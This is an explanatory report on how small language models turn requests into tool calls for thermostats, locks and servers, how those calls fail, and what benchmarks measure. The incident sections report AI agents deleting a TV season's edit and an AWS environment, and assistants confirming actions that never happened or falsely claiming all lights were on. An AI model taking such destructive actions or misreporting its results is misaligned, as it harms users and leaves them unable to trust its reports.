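# Small language models that control heating, locks and servers: how their tool calls go wrong, and how far task-specific fine-tuning helps

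## How a small language model turns a request into an action

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, adding each token to the text before producing the next. The largest models run in data centres. A small language model has up to about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and fits on a phone, a home hub or one modest graphics card.

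Developers now use small language models to let people change a thermostat, lock a door or restart a server by saying or typing an ordinary sentence. Sometimes the model picks the wrong device, or the right device and the wrong value, and some actions can't be undone. To reduce these errors, developers of small models most often recommend task-specific fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on example requests and commands from one application. How much this helps, if at all, depends on what the model contributes between the request and the action, which is less than people tend to assume.

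### From the sentence to the heating

*Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) uses a small home as an example. The living room has a light and a thermostat, the balcony has a second light, and the front door has a lock. Each light's brightness can be set from 0 to 100, and the thermostat can be set from 16 to 30 °C. Suppose the thermostat is set to 21 °C and somebody says "make the living room two degrees cooler".

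A speech recogniser first turns the spoken request into text. *Whistle* (Mroz and Ndubuaku, 2026) presents a recogniser of only 16.9 MB that runs on the same device as the language model, so the recording never has to leave the house.

The text then goes to an ordinary program, written by people, which prepares the model's input, or prompt. The program keeps a device registry, the current list of devices with the operations each supports and the values each accepts. From the registry it derives the tools. A tool is a function that software offers to the model, and the values passed to it are its arguments. The model never sees the function's code. It gets a tool schema, a piece of text with the tool's name, a description, and the names, types and limits of the arguments. For the thermostat the schema might be:

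```json
{
  "name": "set_temperature",
  "description": "Set the target temperature of a room, in degrees Celsius",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "room": {"type": "string", "enum": ["living_room"]},
      "temperature": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 16, "maximum": 30}
    },
    "required": ["room", "temperature"]
  }
}
```

The notation is JSON, a common format for structured data, and "enum" lists the only permitted values. The documentation for Cactus' *Needle 2*, a small model made for this work, uses the same layout.

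A schema describes what the thermostat can do but not what it is doing now, so the program adds the device state to the prompt. The prompt that Masood and colleagues wrote for their example home lists the nine available operations, then the state (balcony light on at brightness 80, living room light off, thermostat at 21, front door locked), then the user's words, and ends with an instruction to output only the device calls. Without the line about the thermostat, a model could only guess what temperature to set for "two degrees cooler", because the request doesn't include a starting temperature.

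From this prompt the model produces a tool call, a structured output that names one tool and gives its arguments:

```json
{"name": "set_temperature",
 "arguments": {"room": "living_room", "temperature": 19}}
```

At this point the call is only text. A parser, a routine that converts text into data a program can use, extracts the function name and the two values. The program looks up its own set_temperature function and runs it with those values. The function sends a message to the thermostat, which keeps the heating off until the room has cooled to 19 °C. The model doesn't control the thermostat directly, so if the program discarded the call, the room would stay at 21 °C.

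Software can hide this division between writing a call and executing it. Needle 2 has a command, run(), that takes the model's call, executes the developer's function and returns the result to the model. Another command, complete(), returns the raw call and leaves execution to the developer. Only a program that receives the raw call can check it before execution, which matters for a door lock but hardly at all for a thermostat. In the sample code for Cactus' later model, Needle 3, the program executes a call if its confidence score is at least 0.7, shows the user a less certain call and asks for confirmation, and declines if there is no call.

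After running a call, the program can add the result to the prompt, and the model then writes another call or a reply to the user. Messaging a friend takes two calls in Needle 2, because the model needs the contact's identifier from the address book before it can fill in the recipient. Birkmose, Reece and colleagues, in *On-Device LLMs for Home Assistant*, trained models to write both the call and a spoken reply. The model generates the reply just as it generates the call, so "Done, I've turned it down" is evidence about the heating only if the program has reported back that the function succeeded.

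### The same chain with servers at the end

Nothing in this arrangement is peculiar to homes. Take a small company with three servers: web-1 and web-2 share the visitors to its website, and db-1 holds the database that both of them need. The registry now lists machines, the state records which of them are responding, and one of the tools is restart_server:

```json
{
  "name": "restart_server",
  "description": "Restart one server. Its services stop until it is back up",
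  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "server": {"type": "string", "enum": ["web-1", "web-2", "db-1"]}
    },
    "required": ["server"]
  }
}
```

An employee types "web-2 has frozen, restart it", and the correct call is:

```json
{"name": "restart_server", "arguments": {"server": "web-2"}}
```

A wrong server name can do more damage than a slightly wrong temperature, although the server call looks easier, with one argument, three possible values and no arithmetic. A model that writes 18 instead of 19 makes the room a degree too cold, and the user can ask for a correction. No wrong server name is close to correct in this way, and writing db-1 instead of web-2 takes down the whole site when only half of it needed repair.

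### Four tests for a call

A call can go wrong in ways that need quite different detectors, so it helps to keep four tests apart.

| Test | Condition | A failure in the home | A failure among the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The program can read the output as a call | The closing bracket is missing | The model writes "restarting web-2 now" in place of a call |
| Schema | The tool exists and every argument has a permitted type and value | A temperature of 35 | A server named web-4 |
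| Meaning | The call does what the user wanted | 17 °C for "two degrees cooler" than 21 | web-1, when the employee wrote web-2 |
| Safety | Carrying out the call now does no unacceptable harm | Unlocking the front door, as asked, with everyone asleep | Restarting web-1, as asked, while web-2 is down |

Software can run the parsing and schema tests without understanding the request. For example, comparing 35 with a maximum of 30 takes one line of code. Needle 2 applies both tests while the model is still writing, by blocking tokens that would break the format or a declared limit.

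A call's meaning has to be checked against what the user intended, and the request is only partial evidence of that. Even a request to make the room two degrees cooler is ambiguous, because a thermostat has both a measured temperature and a target. After a sunny afternoon, the room may be at 23 °C while the target is still 21 °C. Masood and colleagues subtract from the thermostat's current value and get 19 °C, which is a sensible convention, but some users will not have had it in mind.

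A program can only partly check whether an action is safe. For example, it can refuse to restart one web server while the other is down, but only if someone has written that rule and the recorded state of the servers is up to date.

A tool call can pass both a parser and a schema check and still be judged wrong, as one request from *Trail* shows. Masood and colleagues gave "set the balcony light to 150%" to three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, and asked for calls in a dotted notation such as balcony.light.set_brightness(50). The version with 3 billion parameters put a colon where a dot belonged, which a parser catches. The 1.5-billion version passed on the value 150, which a schema check catches. The 7-billion version wrote 100, which passes both checks. Masood and colleagues still count that call as wrong because their scheme requires the model to refuse impossible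 values. This is debatable, since plenty of people who ask for 150% would be happy with full brightness, but the dispute is about what the request means, which no format check could settle.

When asked to turn on the living room light at brightness 40 and make it two degrees cooler, from 21 °C, the three models set the thermostat to 20, 18 and 19 °C, in order of increasing size. All three values fall within the allowed range of 16 to 30 °C, so a schema check would have accepted them. Only the largest model set the right temperature, but it left out the brightness setting. These are single outputs from an older model family, so they show that such errors can happen but not how often. They also suggest that subtraction is better left to ordinary code when possible. In the system that Masood and colleagues built, ordinary code computes 21 − 2 from the recorded state.

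### Why anyone uses a small model

Much stronger models are available over a network connection. Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers, puts the leading cloud models at 500 billion to 2 trillion parameters, against 1 to 7 billion for the models that typically run on its AI add-on board, and it does not claim that the small models match the large ones in knowledge. In *SmartEdge Assistant*, a student project, Homberger and Hintermann (2025) tested models on home control, and the cloud model GPT-5 did best, though not perfectly. The reasons to use a small local model instead are privacy, operation during outages, shorter delays and lower cost, but they are not equally strong.

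Privacy is the strongest reason to run the model locally in a home. The prompt sent to a cloud model contains both the user's request and the state of the devices, such as whether the front door is locked, which lights are on and how warm each room is. A few weeks of these prompts would show fairly well when the house is empty. *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025), from the widely used home automation program Home Assistant, sets out the aim of a local, private voice assistant, though users can still connect a cloud model.

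A light that depends on a distant data centre stops responding when the internet connection fails, which is irritating. The same failure is worse for the servers, because a network fault is one of the times when someone most wants to restart a machine.

The evidence on delay is mixed. A local model doesn't have to send the request to a data centre, but it has to do all the computing on whatever hardware is on site. Homberger and Hintermann found that their assistant needed high-end consumer equipment to run locally and was still slow. On a workstation graphics card, Masood and colleagues measured a median of about half a second per request for a fine-tuned model of 4 billion parameters. That is quick enough for a light switch, but few homes have such a card running day and night. Much of the computing goes into reading the input, which is long and keeps changing as device states, sensor readings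 and recent events are updated, while the output is one short command. Raspberry Pi warns that its computer's main processor can be much slower at this reading step than the add-on board it sells. The example home has nine operations for the model to read, compared with about 140 in each of the simulated homes in HomeBench, the test collection that Masood and colleagues adapted.

Cost also depends on hardware. A local model incurs no fee per request, but the equipment and electricity still cost money, as Edge0 (2026), a developer of local models, acknowledges. Local models can also be large. Edge0's own release has 145 billion parameters and runs on a suitable laptop with a peak of 29 GB of memory, so anyone with a powerful enough machine can have privacy and independence from the network while using a large model. Models have to be small when people want to run them on a cheap hub, a phone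 with a battery to protect, or a chip inside an appliance. Needle 2 needs about 28 MB of memory for a whole session, roughly a thousandth of the Edge0 model's peak.

The models built for such devices are much smaller than the 8-billion-parameter limit. Google's *FunctionGemma* has 270 million parameters and turns plain language into function calls on phones and similar hardware. Google offers it mainly as a base for further training, which raised its accuracy on a set of phone commands from 58% to 85%.

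GigaEdge-LLM, released on 26 November 2026, has 129 million parameters and only handles home control, mainly in Russian. According to Local Model Watch's *「GigaEdge-LLM」スマートホーム特化の129M言語モデル* (2026), it covers 28 types of device, and its developers deliberately left out music, timers and questions about the time. They cut its vocabulary to 8,448 tokens, compared with about 256,000 for FunctionGemma. They also put the fixed description of the home before the user's words, so the processor can reuse most of its work on that part between requests. The model outputs an average of 26 tokens per turn.

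Needle 2 is even smaller, with 45 million parameters stored at two bits each. The model and its software fit in a single 14 MB file. It was available by 19 August 2026, when Horsey (2026) described it in *Needle 2 Local AI Packs a 45-Million Parameter LLM Into Just 14MB* as suited to the ESP32-S3 microcontroller. Raspberry Pi presents Needle as a way to run actions locally without an AI accelerator or an internet connection. Cactus reports 500 tokens per second on a Raspberry Pi 5. At that rate, 25 tokens of output take 0.05 seconds once the prompt has been processed, so the argument from delay does hold for a model this small.

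Google also proposes that FunctionGemma handle common commands on the device and pass harder ones to a larger model. If the larger model runs in the cloud, only the requests handled on the device keep the benefits of privacy and protection from outages. The system also has to sort easy requests from hard ones, and a request that sounds easy can be ambiguous. The example home has two lights, but when told to "Turn off the light", all three Qwen2.5 models switched off the one in the living room without asking which light the user meant.

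## What a wrong action can do to a heated home or a running server

Switching off the wrong light wastes a few seconds of somebody's time, but the same sort of wrong guess is more serious when the device is a lock or a boiler. A wrong sentence in a chat window does no harm until a person reads it, believes it and acts on it, so there are several chances to catch the mistake. A tool call gives the user no such chance, because the program runs it within a fraction of a second and the user finds out afterwards, if at all.

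Masood and colleagues gave their three Qwen2.5 models the request "good night, secure the front door". The two smaller models wrote invalid calls, so an unlocked door would have stayed unlocked. The largest wrote two calls, the first to unlock the door and the second to lock it. If both succeed, the door ends up locked and nobody notices the mistake, but if the lock jams after the first call, the door stays unlocked while the household sleeps.

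Some actions are also irreversible. In October 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, and the deletion wiped out months of work a few weeks before release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). Anyone can set a thermostat back to 21 °C, but that doesn't repair a pipe that burst in the meantime.

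Errors last longer when nobody knows about them. In September 2026, dozens of people using Gemini, Google's cloud assistant, on their watches complained that it confirmed smart home actions that had never happened (McNeal, 2026, *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home*). The same requests worked from phones and smart speakers. Someone in the room can see that a lamp is still off, but someone in bed who has asked the assistant to lock the back door has to rely on its confirmation.

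### Heating

The thermostat in the example home accepts any setting from 16 to 30 °C. In its *Housing and Health Guidelines*, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2018) gives 18 °C as a safe minimum for the general population in cold seasons and adds that older people, children and the chronically ill may need more. An earlier WHO working group found no demonstrable risk to healthy, sedentary people between 18 and 24 °C. Eight of the thermostat's fifteen whole-degree settings lie outside that range, and a schema check accepts all eight.

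It is harder to say how much harm a cold room does. All six studies of indoor temperature and blood pressure that WHO's reviewers examined linked colder rooms to higher pressure. In a British study, pressure was 0.5 mmHg higher for each degree colder, so a room three degrees too cold would go with a small rise of about 1.5 mmHg. In a Scottish study, people whose homes were below 16 °C had nearly five times the odds of high blood pressure. WHO also cites an estimate of 38,200 excess winter deaths a year from cold housing in 11 European countries. It rates the evidence that warming a cold house protects the heart and lungs as moderately certain, and says nobody has established the exact temperature at which harm begins.

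Most of this evidence concerns people who live in cold homes, not those who spend one night in a cold room. For most healthy adults, the worst effect of a single night at 16 °C will be poor sleep. The harm from a wrong setpoint therefore depends mainly on how long it stays wrong and who is in the room.

A wrong setpoint can also overheat a home. In February 2016, some customers of Hive, a smart thermostat brand owned by British Gas, found their homes heating to 32 °C. Engadget's *Hive feels the heat after smart thermostat glitch* (2016) quotes Hive's explanation that a certain sequence of commands in its iPhone app could raise the temperature to that level. Osborne (2016), in *Hive heating app glitch sends people's homes soaring to 32C*, reports that more than 30 of Hive's 300,000 users complained, though it was unclear how many homes the fault had affected.

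Hive told customers to turn the heating down by hand. An adult who is awake and at home can do that easily, but a baby or someone who can't get out of bed can't. The outcomes WHO chose for its review of hot rooms include heatstroke, dehydration and death.

When the model picks the wrong room, the room that needed heat stays cold and another gets heat that nobody asked for. In one test, Masood and colleagues asked models to turn on the air conditioning in a bedroom that had none. The models should have refused, but two of them raised the living room thermostat from 21 °C, one to 24 °C and the other to 26 °C, so a person who wanted a cooler bedroom would have got a warmer living room. They might not find out until the next morning, because people seldom check a room they aren't in. Bedroom temperature also seems to matter more for health. In a modelling study that WHO reviewed, the lung function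 of children with asthma depended more on bedroom temperature than on living room temperature.

The worst ordinary heating error is switching the heating off during a frost. In January 2016 a software bug drained the batteries of Nest thermostats across the United States during a cold spell. A *New York Times* reporter, in an article that NDTV republished as *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, described setting the thermostat to 70 °F (21 °C) for the night. A crying baby woke the family at 4 a.m. The thermometer in the baby's room read 64 °F (just under 18 °C), and the Nest was off.

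Nest traced the bug to a December update that had caused no visible trouble for about two weeks. The company said it had fixed the problem for 99.5% of customers, but the repair could take nine manual steps, including removing the thermostat from the wall and charging it for more than an hour, which owners who were away could not do. According to HotHardware's *Nest Thermostats Knocked Offline During Dead of Winter Due to Software Bug*, one owner who had already moved out of a house that was about to change owners said the pipes had frozen overnight. Water expands as it freezes and can split a pipe, and the leak often starts only when the ice melts.

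The Nest fault also shows how one error can affect many separate homes. A single update reached many thermostats, and they failed in the same cold weeks. A language model installed in many homes carries a similar risk, because identical copies tend to make the same mistake when given the same words and a similar list of devices.

A call that switches the heating off is the same text in July and in January, but it is dangerous only in cold weather. The prompt in the example home does not include the outdoor temperature.

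### Restarting a server

If web-2 freezes and the model restarts web-1 instead, the small company loses its only working web server, and its website is down until web-1 is back.

Even a correct restart erases whatever the machine held only in memory. Customers halfway through an order may have to begin again. A calculation that has been running for six hours starts over unless the program saved its intermediate results.

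The server also takes longer to recover than it took to go down. Many servers keep recent results in a cache, a store in fast memory, so that they don't have to compute or fetch them again. A restart usually empties it. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on keeping large services running, explains that some of the company's services answer most requests from a cache, and that when the cache is empty, every request takes a lot of work to answer. Some caches only shorten the wait, but some services have come to depend on theirs without anyone planning it, and they can't handle their normal load until the cache refills.

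While one machine is down, its work moves to the others. In Google's example, one group of servers is handling 1,000 requests a second when a second group fails, and the load on the first rises to 1,200, which is more than it can handle. Its servers run out of memory or processor time and start to crash or miss deadlines, and they successfully answer well below the original 1,000 requests a second. Google calls this a cascading failure, in which each crash puts more load on the remaining servers and makes the next crash more likely. It can happen in as little as a couple of minutes.

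Automatic retries add to the load, because a program that gets no response usually sends the request again. If three layers of software each make up to four attempts, a single click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database when it is least able to handle them.

Once a service is in this state, a small cut in traffic may not rescue it. Google describes a service that was healthy at 10,000 requests a second and began to crash at 11,000. Lowering traffic to 9,000 would almost certainly not be enough, because by then most of the servers are down and each one that returns is overloaded and fails again. If a tenth of the servers are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover.

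When a company runs its site on two servers, the harm from a mistaken restart depends on their load. If each runs at less than half its capacity, one can handle all the traffic while the other is out for a minute or two. If each runs at 70%, the one still running receives 140% of the load it can handle. The model can't distinguish these cases unless the program includes the current load in the prompt.

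A wrong action can also stop a database from accepting changes. A company may keep copies of its database on three servers so that the data survives the loss of one. Many such systems accept a change only when a majority of the copies (two of three, or three of five) confirm it, since otherwise two groups of servers that had lost contact with each other could accept contradictory changes. A three-copy database keeps working with one server down but stops accepting changes with two down.

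Restarting one healthy copy of the database is usually safe, but it stops the database if another copy is already down. A request to "restart the database servers" is riskier. The model may write three calls, each naming a real server and matching what the employee said, and if the program runs them all at once, the database stops. An experienced administrator would restart one server, wait for it to catch up, and then restart the next, but the restart_server schema doesn't specify that order.

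### Two outages at Amazon

In the clearest case of a wrong argument taking down servers, the mistake was made by a person rather than a model. In February 2017 an engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, was investigating a slow billing system for S3, a storage service that many websites rely on. The engineer was authorised to remove a small number of servers and followed an established procedure, but entered one input incorrectly and removed a larger set, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. Axios' *Amazon blames human error for Tuesday's massive AWS outage* (2017) reports that the mistake forced a full restart of the system. The outage lasted more than four hours, from 9:37 a.m. to 1:54 p.m. Pacific time, according to Fortune (2017).

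A second case, from December 2025, did involve an AI agent, but the parties disagree about its part in the outage. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* gives both accounts. Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change an AWS system. Kiro's plan was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

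Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It also rejected the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS.

The two accounts of the December incident conflict less than the tone of Amazon's reply suggests, because the *Financial Times* described what the agent did and Amazon explained why it was able to do it. Kiro had a human operator's permissions, and no second person had to approve its changes, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done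 the same damage, but the agent still chose a bad plan. For anyone connecting a model to servers, permissions are easier to fix than the agent's choices, and tighter permissions limit the damage any single error can do.

None of these incidents is known to have involved a small language model. The thermostat faults and the S3 outage involved no language model at all, while Gemini and Kiro rely on large models in the cloud. News searches in December 2026 found no reports of a small model causing an accident in a home or server room. This is weak reassurance, because a family that wakes up in a cold house rarely calls a newspaper and may not know that a language model wrote the command.

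### What the errors cost per day

Frequent small errors and rare large ones are hard to compare by intuition. The expected daily loss puts them on one scale. It is the number of commands a day multiplied by the sum, over every kind of error, of its probability times its cost:

**L = N × (p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₖcₖ)**

Here N is the number of commands, p is the chance that a command leads to a particular error, and c is what that error costs, in money or any other consistent unit. Suppose a household gives 20 commands a day and counts the annoyance of a wrong lamp as 1. The other figures are invented for illustration:

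| Error | Chance per command | Cost | Average frequency | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong lamp | 10% | 1 | Twice a day | 20 × 0.10 × 1 = 2 |
| Heating failure | 0.1% | 1,000 | Once in 50 days | 20 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 20 |

The family would complain about the lamps, but the heating accounts for 20 of the 22 units of loss. A developer who judged improvements by accuracy would fix the lamps first, even though halving the heating failures would prevent more loss. Eliminating every lamp error would raise the share of correct commands from 89.9% to 99.9% but reduce the loss only from 22 to 20. Halving the heating failures would raise accuracy by just 0.05 percentage points but reduce the loss from 22 to 12.

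With these probabilities, heating is the larger problem whenever a heating failure is more than 100 times as bad as switching the wrong lamp, and a burst pipe easily is. The result therefore doesn't depend much on exactly how bad the failure is. The probability is less reliable than the estimate of harm, since it takes thousands of test requests to show that an error happens only once in a thousand.

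A heating failure does almost no harm in July but a great deal in January when nobody is home, so a single yearly average can mislead in both seasons. The formula also treats a thousand small losses as equal to one loss a thousand times larger. That is reasonable for a household weighing nuisances, but it is a poor guide for a company that would not survive losing its only database, however unlikely that is.

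An accuracy figure shows how often a model makes errors, but not how much harm they do. At 85% accuracy, 20 commands a day produce 20 × 0.15 = 3 errors, or 21 a week. All three daily errors could involve the wrong lamp, or one of them could unlock the front door. Masood and colleagues report that their own system, Trail, scored 85.3% on a test with altered homes and device descriptions. A fine-tuned model of 4 billion parameters scored 69.8%, which would mean about six errors a day. The test was deliberately hard, so a household making routine requests should see fewer.

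### Several commands in one sentence

People often ask for more than one thing at a time. "Good night" might mean locking the door, turning off two lights, lowering the heating and switching off the oven. If the model gets each of the five sub-commands right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

**0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77**

So the routine goes at least partly wrong on nearly one night in four. The user may not notice, because four of the five actions happened and the dark house looks as it should.

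Real errors aren't independent, though it is convenient to assume they are. Shahriar and Mastoi (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Generation*, tested five models of under 2 billion parameters on 100 requests, 20 for each of five simulated tools. Every request named the tool and supplied all the values, so the models only had to copy them into the right format. Qwen2.5-1.5B, set to always choose its most probable next token, succeeded on 75% of the requests. It got all of the calculation, email and to-do requests right, 75% of the web searches and none of the weather requests.

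If each call independently had a 75% chance of success, a routine using the calculator, email and to-do tools would succeed 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 42% of the time. The results for each tool instead imply that this routine would always succeed and that any routine including the weather tool would always fail. Shahriar and Mastoi attribute the weather failures to broken formatting, which a program can at least detect. In a home, the same pattern could mean that a model controls every lamp correctly but always fails to lock the back door.

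If the five possible errors in the good-night routine never happen on the same night, their probabilities add up to 5 × 5% = 25%, and the whole routine succeeds 75% of the time. If they always happen together, it succeeds 95% of the time. The 77% from the independence assumption is therefore close to the worst case for overall success. When errors cluster, fewer nights have a fault, but a night when the door, the oven and the heating all go wrong can do more harm than three nights with one fault each.

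## The errors small models make and what shrinking a model does to them

Several of the errors described so far come from one small test, in which Masood and colleagues gave seven requests to three sizes of Qwen2.5. Together the requests produced nearly every kind of error, and they are few enough to look at one by one.

| Request | Expected answer | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
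|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim the balcony light to 50% | Balcony light to 50 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Make it a bit warmer (21 °C now) | Thermostat to 22 | Thermostat to 24 | Correct | Correct |
| Turn on the bedroom AC (there is none) | Refusal | Living room thermostat to 24 | Living room thermostat to 26 | `bedroom.AC.on()` |
| Turn off the light | Refusal | Living room light off | Living room light off | Living room light off |
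| Set the balcony light to 150% | Refusal | Balcony light to 150 | Balcony light to 120, with a colon in place of a dot | Balcony light to 100 |
| Switch on the living room light at 40 and cool the room by 2 degrees (21 °C now) | Light to 40, thermostat to 19 | Light on, thermostat to 20, no comma between the calls | Light on, thermostat to 18 | Light on, thermostat to 19 |
| Good night, secure the front door | `front_door.lock.lock()` | `lock(front_door)` | `front_door.lock()` | Unlock, then lock |

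### Six kinds of error

The prompt required commas between calls, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model ran its two calls together when it answered the two-part request about the light and the heating. A parser that splits text at commas would get one long string that it can't interpret. Unreadable output is the least dangerous error, because nothing happens and the program can detect the failure, then query the model again or tell the user.

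The 7-billion-parameter model invented the tool `bedroom.AC.on()`, which is readable but refers to a device the home doesn't have. The two smaller models also invented tools when they tried to lock the front door. The real function is `front_door.lock.lock()`, which names the room, the device and the operation in that order. A person would understand `lock(front_door)`, but a program that looks up the exact name finds nothing and leaves the door as it was.

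A misrouted call is harder to catch because the tool exists. When told to secure the front door, the 7-billion-parameter model first called the unlock function. The prompt that Masood and colleagues publish is for the first of the seven requests, and it lists the door as already locked. If the door was also locked for this request, the model would have unlocked it in order to lock it again.

In a wrong-argument call, the tool is right but a value is wrong, missing or made up. The 1.5-billion-parameter model answered "a bit warmer" with 24 °C when the expected value was 22 °C. People differ on how much "a bit" is, and Masood and colleagues' own system, Trail, was further from their expected value, at 26 °C. All three models also switched on the living room light without setting its brightness to the expected 40, which is harder to classify. In this home, switching on a light and setting its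 brightness are separate tools, so strictly the models chose the wrong tool. With a single set_light tool that took an optional brightness, the same mistake would be a missing argument.

Models also act on requests that are impossible or ambiguous. When told to "turn off the light", all three wrote a command to turn off the living room light, although Masood and colleagues expected a refusal because the home has two lights. In the published prompt, however, the living room light is already off and the balcony light is on, so the command changes nothing. The request may not be ambiguous, since many people would turn off the balcony light, but the living room light is the wrong answer either way.

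It is arguably unfair to count these as failures to refuse, because the published prompt asks only for device calls and never mentions refusal. Refusal is the expected answer to three of the seven requests, so a model could get those three right only by disobeying the prompt.

The sixth error, a false report of success, can't appear in a test where the model outputs only tool calls. Liquid AI, a developer of small models, shows an example in its guide to building a local home assistant. When a user asked the assistant to turn on all the lights, the model called set_scene, a tool that adjusts several devices at once, chose the film-night scene and reported that every light was on. The scene change may well have succeeded, in which case a message confirming that the function had worked would not have prevented the false report. The program would have had to send back the actual state of each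 light.

### What the accuracy figures count

Researchers score tool calls in several ways, and the same outputs can look good or bad depending on the measure. Tool-name accuracy is the share of calls in which the model names the right tool, whatever it puts in the arguments. Full-call accuracy also requires every argument to be present with the right value. Exact-match accuracy is the share of requests for which the model writes every necessary call correctly and adds no others.

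Four of the seven requests can be carried out, and together they need five calls. Leaving the missing comma aside, the three models score as follows:

| Model | Right tool | Right tool and values | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 3 of 5 calls | 1 of 5 calls | 1 of 4 requests |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 3 of 5 calls | 2 of 5 calls | 2 of 4 requests |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4 of 5 calls | 4 of 5 calls | 2 of 4 requests |

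The 7-billion-parameter model wrote twice as many correct calls as the 3-billion-parameter model, but the two scored the same on exact match, which fails a whole request for one missing setting or extra call. A two-part request failed because a brightness setting was missing, and the request about the door failed because of one extra call.

Tool-name accuracy can be badly misleading when the device is passed as an argument. The small company's restart_server tool takes the server's name as an argument, so a model that restarts web-1 whenever somebody asks for web-2 still has a tool-name accuracy of 100%.

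Some researchers give partial credit. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *HomeBench*, report exact success alongside a score called F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's calls that are correct) with recall R (the share of the required calls that the model wrote):

**F1 = 2PR / (P + R)**

"Secure the front door" required one call, but the 7-billion-parameter model wrote two. The first unlocked the door and the second was correct. Precision was therefore 0.5 and recall was 1, which gives F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67 out of a possible 1, despite the unlocking call.

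Another method is to run the calls and check the result. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, uses a simulated home and checks whether the right devices end up in the right state while all others stay unchanged. This is fairer when a model reaches the goal by an unexpected route, but it would also pass the answer that unlocks the door and then locks it, because the door ends up locked.

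Exact match, at least as Masood and colleagues define it, also misses some errors because it ignores the order of the calls. Order rarely matters for lamps, but it matters a great deal when web-1 has to be running again before web-2 goes down.

### Copying values into a call

Filling in a call normally requires a model to find the device, work out the value and decide whether to act at all. Shahriar and Mastoi removed all three difficulties by supplying the tool and the values in each of their 100 requests, so the model only has to copy them into JSON. They ran their five untuned models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and with sampling, which draws at random from the likely ones.

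The scoring was lenient. A clean-up program removed code-block markers, kept only the text between the first opening brace and the last closing one, and accepted extra arguments.

| Model | Parameters | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54 billion | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 billion | 72% | 32% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat | 1.10 billion | 0% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.41 billion | 0% | 3% |
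| Phi-1.5 | 1.42 billion | 0% | 0% |

The best result, 79% (95% confidence interval 70% to 86%), depends almost entirely on the clean-up. Of the 1,000 raw outputs, only 5 were valid JSON, all from Qwen2.5-1.5B with sampling. Others wrapped the call in an explanation, repeated it, broke off halfway or contained a Python program.

Format was also the main problem after the clean-up. Shahriar and Mastoi's stage-by-stage results add up to 732 failures. The program still couldn't read the output in 688 of them, the tool was wrong in 27, an argument was missing in 14 and a value was wrong in 3. (Their text gives a total of 658, which doesn't match these results, but about nine in ten of those are also unreadable.) With greedy decoding, all 75 outputs from Qwen2.5-1.5B that the program could read were completely correct.

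With sampling, the same model's success rate rose from 0% to 70% on weather requests and fell from 100% to 70% on calculations. The weather result probably improved because all 20 requests follow one template, so a model that always takes the most probable token can make the same formatting mistake 20 times. Sampling adds some randomness, which breaks this pattern but also spoils some answers that were right. The two effects nearly cancel out for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 19 requests succeeding only with sampling and 15 only without it. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 10 requests succeeded only with sampling and 50 only without it.

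These figures make small models look worse than they are in 2026. Phi-1.5 and Pythia date from 2023, and TinyLlama and Qwen2.5 from 2024. Several of the five are base models, trained to continue text rather than follow instructions. Shahriar and Mastoi also left out the chat templates, which mark where the user's message begins and ends, and cut every output off at 150 tokens. A developer starting today would choose a newer model and block malformed output during generation.

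Parameter count alone is a poor guide to a model's score, and this result is likely to hold for newer models. Three models with 1.1 to 1.4 billion parameters scored close to zero, while one with half a billion reached 72%.

### Finding the answer in the description of the home

A household request rarely contains everything the tool call needs. The model has to find the right device in a long description, read its current setting and detect when the device isn't there. Li and colleagues tested 13 models on this in 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices. Some requests are valid, some ask for a device or function that the home lacks, and some combine valid and invalid instructions. The models can refuse in this test, because the prompt tells them to write error_input when they can't carry out a request.

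Qwen2.5-7B hardly used it. With instructions alone, the model got 30.4% of valid single-device requests right and not one of the 6,765 impossible ones. Adding four worked examples to the prompt helped every model, and the table gives exact success with those examples:

| Model | Valid, one device | Impossible, one device | Several devices, partly impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.0% | 14.1% | 0.5% |
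| Qwen2.5-32B | 77.2% | 69.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.3% | 35.8% | 3.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 59.7% | 21.7% | 1.6% |
| Gemma2-27B | 79.4% | 11.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 74.3% | 87.1% | 23.4% |

Within each family, larger models carry out valid requests more reliably, but they aren't consistently better at refusing impossible ones. Qwen2.5-32B refused impossible requests about twice as often as Qwen2.5-72B, and Gemma2-9B refused them about twice as often as Gemma2-27B. So small size alone doesn't explain why a model is bad at refusing.

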